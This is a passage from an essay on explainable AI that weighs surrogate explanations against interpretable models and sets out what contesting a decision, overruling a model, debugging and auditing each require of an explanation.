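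An organisation can't assume that readability triples the correction rate, since in the apartment-pricing experiments people who saw the model's formula corrected its large mistake less often than people who did not. It has to measure both rates with its own staff. This is compatible with London's position. According to Grote, London wants trials to measure what happens to patients, and such a trial would count the reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument is therefore a stronger objection to comparing only benchmark scores than to London's position.

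If no one reviews a model's outputs, the final error rate is the model's own. That favours the more accurate model, but it also leaves nobody to stop a strange decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque models that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

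Counting errors also leaves out fairness. Babic and colleagues make an exception for a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines. They would accept a less accurate model there if it were interpretable, for the sake of procedural fairness, because patients competing for the same machine are owed clear rules fixed in advance. This argument does not depend on how often people catch and correct the model's errors.

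### What a false simplification can teach

Rudin agrees with Babic and colleagues that a surrogate misrepresents the model it explains. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts this but argues that a surrogate can still be useful. Scientists often learn from *idealised* models, which are inaccurate by design. Fleisher draws on the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, who have argued that such models can provide real understanding.

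The standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Neither is true, and a longer formula, the van der Waals equation, corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two formulas give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the longer formula about 40. Students who learn the simple law still understand something true about gases, and physicists know roughly when to stop using it.

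A false assumption can make a cause easier to see. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. Biologists explain how this could evolve with a model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This removes the effects of chance and mixing genes, so the benefit of returning favours stands out.

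Fleisher finds three signs that a misdescription is a useful idealisation rather than just a mistake. It makes the model simple enough to grasp, it marks some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and it directs attention to the causes people want to know about. LIME has all three, since it replaces a network with a short sum, gives most inputs no weight, and concentrates on small changes to the case in question, which are often changes a person could make.

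But the comparison is weakest where LIME sets a factor to zero. In physics, setting a factor to zero works as a signal because competent readers know that the real value is not zero. People who use the gas law, for example, know that molecules interact. The refused loan applicant lacks that background knowledge. When LIME gives her steady income a weight of zero, she could easily conclude that the lender ignores income and that she can safely leave her job. The zero was accurate for the changes that LIME tested, but she could not tell from the explanation how far to rely on it.

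Fleisher replies that scientists also have no perfect account against which to compare a model of the climate or of bat evolution. They judge the model by whether its predictions succeed, and Fleisher argues that people should judge surrogates the same way. Fleisher also concedes that explanation methods often disagree and are open to manipulation, so well-supported uses may be rare at present. The argument therefore refutes the claim that no surrogate can provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does. Sullivan also defends idealisation against Rudin and tries to distinguish it from deceptive explanation.

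To pass Fleisher's test, a lender would have to check the surrogate's predictions on cases it was not fitted to and state the range in which they hold. "Your income made no difference" would become "Your income made no difference while your debt and credit history stayed as they are." With those few extra words, she would not have given up her job.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) justifies approximate explanations by their results. It cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the model's output came with a saliency map. The radiologists followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. The paper also points out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that others rely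 on those reasons anyway.

The lung study is good evidence that a map can help with one task, but it does not show that the map described the network correctly. A map might help just by making radiologists look again at a suspicious area. That would be enough for a hospital that wants fewer missed lesions, but not for an engineer who wants to know what the network has learned.

### True of the model, false of the world

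Even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model can mislead someone who takes it as an account of the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network, and present the result as a discovery about the phenomenon. These scientists rely on checking that the model's predictions match real outcomes and that the explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way nature produces the outcomes.

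Better checks of a model's accuracy and an explanation's faithfulness would not show what causes the outcome. Suppose a model predicts storms perfectly from the position of a barometer's needle, and a perfectly faithful explanation reports that the needle was the only input that mattered. Both would pass their checks, but holding the needle still would not prevent a storm. Learning that falling air pressure moves the needle takes a theory of the weather or an experiment.

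A philosopher who thinks reliable methods are enough for knowledge might object that a model with an excellent record needs no such support. Oh and Jin agree about predictions. A sailor can trust a storm forecast without knowing why it works. They deny only that the record supports a claim about causes. They think an explained model can suggest hypotheses worth testing, but scientists still need outside evidence to tell a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

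This is a modest conclusion, since few scientists would announce a mechanism based on an attribution score alone, as Oh and Jin acknowledge. It matters more in hospitals, where people have less time for follow-up experiments. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns that health workers may mistake what causes a model's classification for what causes an illness. A readable model doesn't remove this risk. The pneumonia rule about asthma was easy to read and true of the patients' records, but it didn't show what would happen to patients with asthma who did not get intensive care.

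The warning matters less to someone who wants to know about the model itself. If lower debt would have got the loan applicant approved, that is all she needs to know. Whether lower debt makes people more likely to repay is a question for the lender, and for a court if the lender has to justify its policy.

### What each purpose requires

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining understanding by what a person can do. This helps settle whether a simple explanation is good enough, because an omission that would ruin one task may not affect another.

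A false reason does the most harm to someone who wants to contest a decision, because it leads her to dispute a fact that did not affect the outcome. Fleisher otherwise tolerates false simplifications, but says that the reasons given to an affected person must be true and that she must be able to understand them. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when he rejects a proposal but really fears for his own position. Lack of money might be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his mind.

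Omissions do less harm, as long as the notice includes every fact that could have reversed the decision. If the refused applicant's notice mentions only debt, she may never check her credit history, even though correcting an error there could also have got her the loan. A regulator might look more closely after seeing a stated error rate, but the applicant could not tell from it whether her own notice was wrong. A list of the other facts the model used would help her more, because she could check each one for mistakes.

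**Overruling a model.** A judge who adjusts a risk score for a serious charge needs to know whether the score already counts it. Rudin reports that COMPAS does not, and suspects that many judges don't know this. Suppose a judge thinks a serious charge should add two points to a score of 5. The total should be 7 if the score leaves the charge out, but if the score already includes those two points, adding them again makes it two points too high.

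A judge who was falsely told that the score included the charge would make the same error as one who assumed it because nobody said otherwise. Omission is the greater danger in practice, because a list of a model's top factors never includes what the model ignored. A supplier can fix this by providing a complete list of inputs, which requires no explanation method. The list would not show how much weight each input has, and one input can partly stand in for another, but it would prevent the worst double counting.

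The most important error rate here is the model's own, broken down by type of case. If a doctor knows that a model is wrong for 5% of patients overall but 30% of transplant patients, they have a reason to overrule it more readily for a transplant patient. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring recommend giving doctors this kind of information about a system's reliability and known weaknesses alongside its explanations.

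**Debugging.** A developer can tolerate more false claims in an explanation than anyone else because she can test them by running the model again. Fleisher recounts a case in which LIME showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer who sees that explanation can paste snow behind a husky and check whether the answer changes. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost an hour. If it left out the snow, the fault could reach users. Omissions are therefore usually worse for her than false claims. The exception is a false claim that reassures her, such as one that the background has no weight, because it would also stop her from looking for the fault.

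Even Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use many different approximations of a model to generate ideas for improving it. Rudin objects that a developer with an opaque model and a surrogate has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The extra work is real, and a stated error rate helps to estimate it. If one explanation in five is wrong, the developer should expect to waste about a fifth of her tests. A record of what the explanation leaves out is even more useful, because she can use it to decide where to look next. The error nodes in an attribution graph provide part of this record by showing how much of the output remains unexplained.

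**Auditing.** An auditor has to consider that a system's owner may want to hide something. Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make it harder to investigate a mistake, especially when a system has several opaque parts and the investigator has to combine partial explanations of them. If a system has three parts and each explanation is independently right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

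Falsehoods are dangerous to an auditor, but an auditor who has access to the model can expose them by testing, and the owner may face penalties. Selective omissions are harder to deal with, because an owner who reports only real but harmless factors has not lied, and the auditor may never think to test the factor that was left out. Omission therefore does more harm than falsehood in an audit, unless the auditor can query the model freely.

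A stated error rate is more useful to an auditor than to an applicant, because the auditor judges the system over many cases. But someone other than the owner should choose those cases, and the rate should be broken down by group, in case the errors fall mostly on one of them. An auditor could also use a list of the explanation's omissions to decide what to test. Without such a list, an owner who leaves out a factor can say that all explanations are incomplete. An owner who signs a list as complete when it omits the factor has made a false statement, which an auditor can disprove.
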